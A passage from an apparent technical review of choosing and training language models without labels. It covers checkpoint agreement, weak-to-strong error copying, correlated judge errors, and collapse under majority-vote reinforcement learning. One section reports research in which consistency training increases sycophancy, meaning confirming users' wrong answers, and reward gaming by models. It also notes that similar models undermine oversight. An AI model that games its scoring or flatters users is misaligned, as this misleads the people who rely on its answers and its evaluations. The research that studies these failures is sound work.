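In their reported results, the method beats the last checkpoint by about 1.2 points on average over all 36 combinations. Over 90% of the gain comes from two of the four benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC 2023. Nguyen and colleagues chose $p$ for each model and training dataset by its accuracy on MATH-500, so the gain there includes the kind of same-item optimism that the matched halves measure. AMC 2023 has at most 50 problems, so one problem changes a run's accuracy by at least 2 points. On the other two benchmarks, the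 average gain is about 0.2 points, close to what Chang and colleagues found for agreement.

Checkpoints seem to vary more in reinforcement learning, which leaves more room for both real gains and overestimates. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) found that, in such runs, taking each benchmark's best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed point in training added 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 to the new method. A matched-half test would show how much of this gain remains on new questions.

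### Mistakes that every checkpoint makes

Comparing the matched halves cannot detect errors common to all checkpoints. If every checkpoint gives the same wrong answer to a certain kind of question, that answer becomes the reference and they are all marked correct. Such questions are about equally common in both halves, so they leave $B$ unchanged. Because all checkpoints share the error equally, it doesn't change which one is chosen, but it makes the winner look more accurate than it is.

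Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, give a sense of how common such errors could be. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and tested eight checkpoints on MATH-500. The last checkpoint answered 69.8% of the questions correctly. For 86.6% of the questions, at least one checkpoint was correct, so all eight were wrong on about 13%. The checkpoints may have given different wrong answers to some of these, and the low agreement would then at least hint at a problem.

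On another 17% of the questions, an earlier checkpoint was right and the last was wrong. Agreement can recover the right answer only if it was the most common one. If just one or two checkpoints gave it, it lowers their agreement scores, as on prompt 4 in the example.

Checkpoints from one run are likely to share many errors because they are stages of the same model. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that image classifiers saved along one run made largely similar predictions, much more so than classifiers trained from different random starting weights. This similarity limits how much selection can overfit the items it uses, as Mania and colleagues showed, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence of correctness.

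Adding checkpoints from a second fine-tuning run may not help much, because both runs usually start from the same pretrained model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models trained to judge other models' answers. Two judges trained from the same base with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24.

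## Students that copy their weak supervisor's errors

In weak-to-strong training, a strong student learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. Students tend to share errors because they all learn from the same wrong labels. The developer often has only those labels for choosing between students, so a student that has learned the supervisor's mistakes scores well.

Suppose a supervisor answers 75% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. One student copies every answer, so it is also 75% accurate. A second student is right on 95% of the questions the supervisor gets right and on 55% of those it gets wrong, which makes it 85% accurate.

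| | Student one | Student two |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Agreement with the weak labels | 100% | 82.5% |
| Agreement between two seeds | 100% | 80.5% |

Student two matches the weak labels when both are right (71.25% of questions) and when both are wrong (11.25%), since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. The last row assumes that two training runs make their mistakes independently, apart from the supervisor's influence. Two runs of student two then match on 90.5% of the questions the supervisor gets right and on 50.5% of the others. A developer using either score would keep student one, with an optimism of 25 points and a regret of 10. Real runs would share more mistakes, which would raise student two's score, but never above 100%.

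The example follows a general rule for yes-or-no questions. Let $d$ be the share of questions on which student and supervisor disagree, and $u$ the share on which they disagree and the student is right. Then

$$A_{\text{student}} = A_{\text{supervisor}} - d + 2u$$

The student beats its supervisor only if it is right in more than half of their disagreements. Agreement with the weak labels is $1-d$, which shows how often the two disagree but not which of them is right. A perfect student would disagree with this supervisor on the 25% of questions the supervisor gets wrong, so its agreement would be 75%, lower than that of both students in the table. A student that reversed a random quarter of the weak labels would also have 75% agreement, but only 62.5% accuracy.

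### Stopping by the weak labels

Few studies directly test label-free selection in weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues compared one score with the oracle, but only for choosing when to stop training. Nobody seems to have ranked a varied pool of weak-to-strong students by confidence, consistency and agreement and reported the regret, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments.

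Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over its supervisor as a share of the gain the same student would make if it trained on true labels. If training on true labels gave 95% accuracy in the example, student two would recover half of the gap and student one would recover none.

In the language classification experiments, training stopped when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out examples. This recovered about 5 percentage points more of the accuracy gap than training to the end, but about 10 points less than stopping at the highest true accuracy. If the gap is 20 points of accuracy, losing 10% of it lowers accuracy by 2 points. The real loss is probably a little smaller, because picking the stopping point with the highest measured accuracy tends to overstate how accurate the student is there (the winner's curse).

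The oracle has an advantage because the student overfits to the supervisor's errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. In the experiments of *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a student trained until it fitted all its weak labels had an error close to the supervisor's, so a developer who waited for the best fit to those labels would lose nearly all of the student's gain over the supervisor.

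Choosing a student's size by its agreement with the supervisor would probably go worse. On the language tasks, larger students were generally more accurate but agreed less with the supervisor, especially on its mistakes. This selection would therefore tend to favour the smallest student. Burns and colleagues did not test it. The result could differ on chess puzzles, where larger students did not reliably do better.

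Burns and colleagues also made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. Burns and colleagues worry that future models, trained on huge amounts of human writing, may be equally good at predicting what a human supervisor would say. Their ordinary students may have been unusually easy cases, because large pretrained models are bad at imitating the errors of small ones.

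### A training term that rewards confidence

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term that trains the student towards its own current answer. Let $f(x)$ be the probability the student gives to "yes", $f_w(x)$ the probability in the weak label, and $\hat f_t(x)$ the student's own answer, which is 1 if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

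where CE is the cross-entropy, which penalises a prediction for departing from its target. This is equivalent to training towards the single target $(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha\hat f_t(x)$.

Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 75%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a student that leans towards "yes", the target is 87.5%. If the student leans towards "no", the target for "yes" is 37.5%, so the student can keep its answer instead of adopting the supervisor's. This helps when the student is right, but the target is calculated the same way when the student is wrong.

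The term can therefore raise a confidence score without any gain in accuracy. For example, a supervisor might be 75% accurate and give every answer a probability of 75%. A student that reproduces these labels exactly has a mean confidence of 75%, which equals its accuracy. If the student gives the same answers but trains with $\alpha = 0.5$, its confidence rises to 87.5%, and with $\alpha = 0.75$ to about 94%, while its accuracy stays at 75%. A developer who chose $\alpha$ by mean confidence would tend to choose the largest value, whether or not it helped. The selector overlaps with the training objective, which is also why entropy failed for TENT. Burns and colleagues did not test selection by confidence.

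A student could also satisfy the confidence term by answering "yes" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each batch so that exactly half of the examples counted as "yes". This had little effect in most settings but helped a lot in a few. The method requires knowing how common each answer is, which they knew because they had balanced the datasets. It does not prevent copying, because a student that copies a balanced supervisor also answers "yes" half the time.

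With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it recovered only 4.6% of the gap on average when the supervisor's answer was in the prompt.

While developing this method, Burns and colleagues evaluated their methods against true labels many times and tuned the settings on smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets. They kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the tasks out of this process, so the gains there are unlikely to come only from the winner's curse. But the search that led to the term also covered several alternatives that brought no improvement, and a developer without true labels could not have repeated it.

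Later results are more mixed. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter student on three question-answering datasets, using two supervisors. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Weak labels only | With confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 77.90 | 82.20 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 65.89 | 62.22 |
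| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 71.99 | 73.37 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 88.10 | 89.50 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 80.85 | 82.53 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 81.37 | 81.34 |

If the term raised confidence in all six cases, as its design suggests, selecting by confidence would always keep the term. That would gain 0.8 points on average, but on BoolQ with GPT-2 the selected student would be less accurate than its supervisor, which scores 64.91%. The developer could not tell from the confidence score which case applied.

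*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight gain with $\alpha$ reduced to 0.2, a value chosen because the term was unstable in small batches. The threshold may contribute to this instability by forcing an even split in every batch. In a balanced dataset, a batch of 32 contains 16 true "yes" examples on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 3, so an even split often puts a few examples on the wrong side.

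### Would another model expose the copying?

Agreement with an outside model can identify the better student if that model's errors are independent of the supervisor's. For example, an outside model that is 80% accurate on all questions agrees with student one on 65% of them and with student two on 71%.

Now suppose the reference is right on 95% of the questions the supervisor gets right, but on only half of those it gets wrong. It is more accurate than before, at nearly 84%, but it agrees with student one on 84% of questions and with student two on 80%. To rank the students correctly, this reference would have to be right on more than 62% of the supervisor's mistakes. (These figures assume that student two and the reference err independently once we know whether the supervisor was right.)

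Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42% against an expected 13%. Some of the excess probably arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The cause matters little for selection, since agreement on wrong answers misleads the developer either way.

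Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even after accounting for provider, architecture and size. In one case, models from Google and Writer with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models worse than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of better models, because it marked their answers wrong when they were right and its own were not. The second case applies to a weak supervisor judging stronger students.

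*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) gives an example with real models. Qwen2.5-72B, grading without an answer key, judged Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, their true accuracies were 41% and 51%. A developer using this judge to choose between them would have picked Qwen2.5-7B, which was 10 percentage points less accurate.

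To measure similarity beyond what two models' accuracies already imply, Goel and colleagues use

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Their full version uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. In the example, $\kappa$ with the supervisor is 1 for student one and 0.46 for student two. The observed agreement needs no labels but the expected agreement does, so a developer could only estimate $\kappa$ on older, labelled questions.

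Across nine judges and 39 models, the judges' scores for models correlated with the models' similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because better models resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

A majority vote has the same weakness when most of its models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate and the best single model was 90.5% accurate. The best model must have disagreed with the vote on at least 6.2% of questions, so its agreement was at most 93.8%. A model that copied the vote would have 100% agreement but only 84.3% accuracy.

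### Faults that consistency can entrench

Burns and colleagues list consistency among the properties a good student should have. It is attractive for weak-to-strong training because it doesn't depend on the weak labels, but a student can be consistently wrong.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how consistency training affects models' existing faults. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to produce 108 models that each had one of four faults. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, over 602 runs, and measured the change in each fault. Most methods trained the model on answers it had generated itself, for instance by sampling three and keeping the one to which it assigned the highest probability.

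| Fault | Runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour spreading from narrow training | 72% |
| Gaming the scoring of a task | 63% |
| Relying on a misleading cue | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grew because it is a stable habit, while gaming a task takes many different forms. The training answers from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for gaming as for sycophancy.

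They also prove that picking the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, and that the effect grows with the number of answers. But in most of their experiments, the fault was about equally common at all scores. Training on a single unselected answer also reduced gaming about as much as choosing among several. They therefore attribute most of the changes to training on the model's own output rather than to selection.

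Sycophancy may be the exception. Training on one unselected answer left it almost unchanged (−0.7 points), while training on the most probable of three raised it by 4.2 points. Having the model revise its own draft raised it by 7.8 points without choosing among candidates, so scoring is at most part of the explanation. The risk also depends on the starting model, as consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models but had almost no effect on versions already tuned to follow instructions.

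None of these runs used a consistency score to choose between finished models. Doing so would probably select a model that always confirms a user's wrong answer over one that confirms it half the time and is right the other half. The first model gives the same response every time, while the second matches itself on only half of repeated trials.

### Choosing the supervisor

A developer with several weak models must also choose which one supplies the labels. The most accurate supervisor need not produce the best student, because the student may learn some of its errors and ignore others. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with equal accuracy but different errors. Students largely ignored random mistakes but quickly learned mistakes that followed a simple pattern, such as mislabeling all the longest prompts.

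Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that fit a linear model. A supervisor's error splits into a part $e_{\parallel}$ that the student can represent, and so learns, and a part $e_{\perp}$ that it filters out. The mean squared errors are

$$R_{\text{supervisor}} = \lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\perp}\rVert^2, \qquad R_{\text{student}} = R_{\min} + \lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2$$

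where $R_{\min}$ is the error the student would have after training on true labels. A supervisor with an error of 4, of which the student learns 1, is therefore a better choice than one with an error of 3 that the student learns in full. In a simulated group of supervisors, accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with value to the student when the errors were structured, compared with 0.70 when they were spread evenly.

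Subtracting the two equations shows that the student improves on its supervisor by $\lVert e_{\perp}\rVert^2 - R_{\min}$. If the student can represent the truth exactly, $R_{\min}$ is zero and the improvement equals the mean squared difference between the student's outputs and the weak labels. In that case, students that disagree more with the weak labels improve more, so selecting for agreement favors the students that improve least. But the student that improves most can still be poor if its supervisor was bad enough.

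Unlabelled data can't always show which student is more accurate. In one of Li and Cai's examples, $u$, $z$ and $v$ are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the student can learn only from $u$ and $z$. The supervisors' labels are $2u+z+v$ and $-2u+z-v$, so their students predict $2u+z$ and $-2u+z$. The truth is either $\tfrac{1}{2}u+v$ or its negative. The students' mean squared errors are 4.25 and 8.25 in the first case, and the reverse in the second. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any label-free rule that picks one student makes the same choice in both and has a regret of 4 in one of them. Training on the average of the two sets of labels gives an error of 2.25 in either case, only 0.25 above that of the best possible mixture.

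A few true labels help a lot in this setting. The expected regret in choosing how to mix the supervisors is roughly $\sigma^2 D/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, $n$ is the number of labels, and $D$ is the number of differences between the students that remain unresolved without labels. $D$ is always smaller than the number of supervisors, however large the student is. Li and Cai's simulations match this rate, but all their experiments are synthetic, and their theory does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

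Evidence from language models is consistent with this but doesn't provide a selection rule. Over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisor. Lang and colleagues train a classifier on labelled data from other tasks to predict, for each question, whether the student already knows the answer. They use the weak label, after some smoothing, only when the student probably doesn't. This gave the best accuracy in all six of their comparisons, including 68.64% on BoolQ with GPT-2, where the confidence term had done harm. For the method to work, the classifier must transfer to the new task, much as source accuracy must in domain adaptation.

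If someone can grade even a few questions, it is best to grade those on which the students disagree. Students one and two differ on 17.5% of questions, and student two is right on 79% of those. Grading 20 of these disagreements would favour student two more than 99% of the time, whereas a random sample of all questions would need about 114 labels to include as many disagreements.

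## When agreement becomes the training reward

A developer can also train a language model on agreement, instead of only choosing finished models by it. In majority-vote reinforcement learning, a model answers each question many times and earns a reward whenever an attempt matches its own most common answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use a loop with four steps:

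1. Take a batch of questions and have the model attempt each one several times.
2. For each question, find the most common final answer.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every attempt that ends in that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Adjust the model's weights to make the rewarded attempts more likely, then return to step 1 with the changed model.

Suppose 20 of 32 attempts at a question end in 12, eight end in 14, and four end in other answers. The average reward is 20/32, or 62.5%, whether the right answer is 12 or 14. If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $q_a$ and makes many attempts, the average reward is close to

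$$\max_a \, q_a$$

This equals 1 only when every attempt gives the same answer, and the right answer doesn't appear in the formula.

The update in step 4 depends on how each attempt's reward compares with the average for its question. Once all 32 attempts agree, every reward equals the average, so the question stops changing the model. If the unanimous answer is wrong, only updates from other questions can correct it.

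He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where the loop leads for a single question. Let $p$ be the current probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the weight of a penalty on changing the model. The best possible next step moves the probability to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, three such steps would raise its probability from 40% to 64%, 83% and then 93%. Real updates produce only part of this increase. He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

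### More pressure than selection can apply

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures, in units called nats, how far a distribution has moved from where it started. For selection, let $u$ be a configuration's rank by score, as a fraction between 0 and 1. A random pick has a uniform $u$, while the best of $k$ independent draws has density $k u^{k-1}$. The divergence between them is

$$\int_0^1 k u^{k-1} \log\!\big(k u^{k-1}\big)\, du = \log k - \frac{k-1}{k}$$

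This is 1.2 nats for eight configurations, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Ties between scores can only make it smaller.

Training has no such fixed limit, because every update starts from an already changed model. If the original model gives an answer with probability $p$, training it to give that answer every time takes at least $-\log p$ nats. This can be as little as 0.7 nats for an answer that had a probability of 50%, but is at least 11.5 for one that had a probability of 1 in 100,000. These figures are only roughly comparable to those for selection, because they describe a model's answers to one question, while the selection figures describe a choice among configurations.

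Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two kinds of pressure on the same answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller proxy models to imitate its scores. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, either by picking the best of $n$ or by reinforcement learning. The proxy's score kept rising under both methods, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score roughly followed

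$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above). Reinforcement learning used many more nats than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal harm.

Their proxy stayed fixed during training, but a majority vote changes with the model. Training can therefore raise the reward by changing the majority answer, as well as by making more of the model's answers match it.

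### Runs that collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of math problems and tested it on other competition problems. On two of the sets, majority-vote rewards did about as well as rewards based on true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, at about three quarters of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, then fell sharply. A run on one of the other sets also collapsed when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

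The fall on DAPO coincided with sudden jumps in the majority-vote reward and in the KL divergence from the original model. The collapsed model wrote what looked like random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. The jump in divergence makes sense, because giving one answer to unrelated questions is a much larger change than settling on the answer the model already favours for each question.

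He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO. They also varied four training settings across five rewards, all computed from the model's own outputs. With nearly every combination, the model eventually got worse, and even the most stable combination lasted only about 1,000 updates. How the model collapsed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of an answer led to very short answers, while rewarding low entropy often led to repetitive padding.

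Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, give an example where the model's reasoning survived but its answers did not. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards, and it improved for a while before collapsing after about 500 updates. At step 846, one question asked how to prepare a sucrose solution. The model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. Both attempts earned the full reward because all the other attempts at those questions also ended in 0. (The run must have been unusually long, since Rahman and colleagues give 496 updates as their standard length.)

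Agreement can also keep rising after accuracy has stopped improving. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 competition problems. The share of attempts that gave the majority answer rose much faster under majority-vote rewards than under rewards based on the true answers, and soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy then levelled off at around step 125. Majority-vote training still raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training on the true answers raised it to 62.7%, but part of that may be memorisation because the model was tested on the same problems.

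### Choosing a checkpoint from a collapsing run

Suppose a developer saves four checkpoints from a training run that collapses and scores each checkpoint by how often its attempts at the same question agree. The figures are invented, but they follow the pattern of the DAPO runs.

| | Start | Step 300 | Step 600 | Step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among attempts | 45% | 65% | 80% | 100% |
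| Accuracy | 20% | 35% | 40% | 2% |

The developer would keep the checkpoint from step 900, which has an optimism of 98 points and a regret of 38. Agreement ranks the checkpoints correctly up to step 600, so a run that stopped by then would not have revealed the problem. Agreement is both the selection criterion and the training objective here, as entropy is with TENT.

Comparing each checkpoint's answers with the most common answers across the run's checkpoints, as Chang and colleagues did for supervised fine-tuning, would work better here. The checkpoint from step 900 answers 0 to everything, so it would rarely match the most common answer unless the developer had saved most of the checkpoints after the collapse.

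High agreement doesn't always mean collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 updates on DAPO subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. With 32 problems, agreement approached 100% and the true reward held up. However, the true reward in their plots stays below about 30% in every run, so the model had probably settled on wrong answers to most of the 32 problems. Its agreement would then overstate its accuracy on them by about 70 points.

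He and colleagues suggest that a small set of problems leads to local overfitting rather than a general change in the model. This may be because a model can learn a separate answer for each of 32 problems, after which all its attempts agree and the reward produces no further updates. With thousands of problems, the updates continue for much longer, and giving the same answer to every problem may be easier to learn than thousands of separate answers.

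### When wrong votes cancel out

Majority-vote training often works well for hundreds of updates even though many of the majority answers are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by noting that each update adds up contributions from a whole batch of questions. A wrong majority answer distorts its own question's contribution, but these distortions largely cancel if they point in unrelated directions.

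Suppose a batch has $B$ questions and the majority is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of them. The useful part of the update grows in proportion to $B$, while unrelated errors add up only in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon B}$. With a large enough batch, the errors become negligible whatever $\varepsilon$ is. If the errors partly share a direction, their size relative to the useful part instead levels off at

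$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

Here $s$ is the typical size of one question's contribution, and $\rho$ measures how closely different questions' contributions align. The subscript $e$ refers to the errors and $g$ to the updates under true rewards.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed updates from the same sampled answers under different rewards. They measured the cosine between each update and the update from true rewards, corrected for the noise of sampling questions. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means the update points away from the true-reward update. The cosine for majority voting was 1 within error on all five models. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

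| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards, some flipped by answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True rewards, more flipped by answer length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The correction can push an estimate slightly above 1. The two middle rows have the same error rate, but only errors that follow a shared rule change the direction of the update.

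Wilson and colleagues could calculate the cosines only from questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers, because true rewards produce no update otherwise. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of the 256 questions in a batch. The cosines therefore omit cases where all 16 attempts at a question are wrong but not identical, even though majority voting still rewards a wrong answer in those cases.

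They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates with each reward. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in the math test set MATH-500. After majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would fix. The training data contained almost none of these problems, so the improvement must have come from updates on other questions. He and colleagues' single-question analysis would predict a smaller improvement.

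True rewards still did better. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true rewards. On the training questions, the majority-vote reward's overestimate of accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points under majority-vote training but stayed at 9 to 10 points under true rewards.

Twenty updates can't show what happens in a long run. Wilson and colleagues used large batches, so their model had produced about 82,000 attempts by then. Shafayat and colleagues' model had produced about 205,000 by step 400, near the start of its peak. Wilson and colleagues' explanation is still compatible with the later collapse. If 0 becomes the majority answer to many questions, the errors all push the model towards writing 0, so they no longer cancel.

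### A race between two answers

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) examine which answer a model settles on when it trains repeatedly on the same question. The model answered ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and they counted a question as locked in once one letter reached 95% probability. They kept training on some of these questions for 300 updates in total, and none of the 1,792 locked answers changed.

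When two answers start out close, luck in the first few votes largely decides which one wins. In the simplest version of their theory, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the runner-up wins with probability

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) = \Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two starting probabilities, $\eta$ is the effective size of an update, $\bar\sigma$ is the accumulated noise of the votes, and $\Phi^{c}(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The runner-up wins half the time from a tie, 16% of the time when the gap $\zeta_0$ equals $\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma$, and 2% of the time when it is twice that.

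This version predicts real training badly because the answers share the network's weights, so making the eight trailing letters less likely also changes the gap between the two leaders. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and included them in the simulated race. In the largest group of runs, the forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared error of a predicted probability) of 0.149, which was 0.075 better than that of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. The forecasts ranked the questions well, but their probabilities were too extreme for some models and too cautious for another.

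On this account, training on a question succeeds when the right answer starts with a clear lead, usually fails when a wrong answer does, and is unpredictable when the two are close. For one model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. He et al. found that a model's initial preferences also tended to persist under a different reward, low entropy. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, training changed whether its preferred answer was right on only three.

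The race and the cancellation of errors describe different ways of training. Most runs in the race experiments train on a single question, so its own votes decide the outcome. Wilson and colleagues estimate that in batches of 64 or more, a question's own votes cause less than 1% of the change in its answers. Hwang and colleagues also trained on sets of up to 64 questions. In sets of 64, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained on each question alone, so the other questions clearly affected the outcome.

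Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote rewards to work when batches are large and varied and each mistake is specific to its question. They expect failure when many questions share a misconception, or when the model revisits the same questions until its errors accumulate. The second prediction fits lock-in but doesn't explain why He and colleagues' runs collapsed on large sets and not on small ones. A wrong lock-in affects the accuracy of one answer, while a collapse affects every question, so conditions that encourage lock-in may still prevent collapse.

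### Which models can learn from their own votes

The choice of model also matters. Rahman and colleagues tested majority-vote rewards on several models with 1,024 training questions. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra training on mathematics, improved without later collapsing. Rewarding the model's confidence instead of agreement led to collapse in every case.

Rahman and colleagues then tried to prepare Llama-3.2-3B, a model that had failed, by fine-tuning it on 43,500 mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. They trained one version on full reasoning and another on final solutions only. Majority-vote training then improved only the version trained on full reasoning. Training on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the gains larger, but didn't help without the reasoning examples. The researchers attribute the difference to faithfulness, meaning that the model's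 reasoning supports its final answer.

A developer can look for a related sign with very few labels. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with true answers, and the models whose reward levelled off quickly tended to be the ones that failed with majority-vote rewards. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 updates, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. Learning the training answers quickly seems to indicate memorisation here.

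### Warning signs and fixed targets

Shafayat and colleagues observed jumps in reward and KL divergence at the same time as the collapse, not before it. A developer can detect these jumps without labels and know to return to an earlier checkpoint, but cannot tell from them which checkpoint is best. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labelled validation set to choose it.

Counting how often each answer appears exposes a classifier that always predicts one class. It also works here, because a sudden rise in answers of zero across unrelated questions would be suspicious. However, it would miss a model that has settled on a different wrong answer to each question.

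Yang and colleagues tried to prevent excessive agreement during training by giving less weight to questions on which the model's attempts produce very few distinct answers. They combined this penalty with a vote that uses the model's confidence, so their results don't isolate the penalty's effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 51.6% with ordinary majority-vote training to 53.8%. The gain on AIME 2024 was 1.5 points, which is less than half a problem out of 30.

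A developer can also compute the majority answers once, before training, and keep them fixed. A model that answers 0 to everything would then earn a reward only where the stored answer is 0. But Wilson and colleagues found that stored answers from the original model, though nearly as accurate as fresh votes, reproduced far less of the update that the true reward would produce. They suggest labelling with the current model because this keeps errors from lining up across questions.

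Rahman and colleagues tested a related fixed target. They replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer to each question and kept these labels fixed throughout training. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models got worse once half were wrong. The wrong labels were specific to each question, so the Qwen result fits the idea that such errors cancel. It also suggests that a changing target contributes to collapse, because some Qwen models that tolerated many fixed errors still collapsed when they trained on their own changing votes. However, the comparison isn't fully label-free, since at least 30% of the fixed labels were true.

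## Checking the winner with an estimator held out of the choice

One proposed remedy for Goodhart effects is to keep a second score out of both training and selection. The developer chooses the winner with score A and then estimates the winner's accuracy with score B, the held-out estimator.

Suppose an analyst has noisy samples of several options and wants to estimate the value of the best one. The highest sample average tends to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. The analyst can instead split the samples into two independent sets, pick an option with the first and estimate its value with the second. Researchers often call this the double estimator, and van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, analyses it as a form of cross-validation.

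To apply this to model selection, write B's score for configuration $i$ as $S^B_i = A_i + e^B_i$. If B's errors average zero and are independent of A's, then for the winner $w$ and the most accurate configuration $b$,

$$E[S^B_w] = E[A_w] = A_b - E[A_b - A_w]$$

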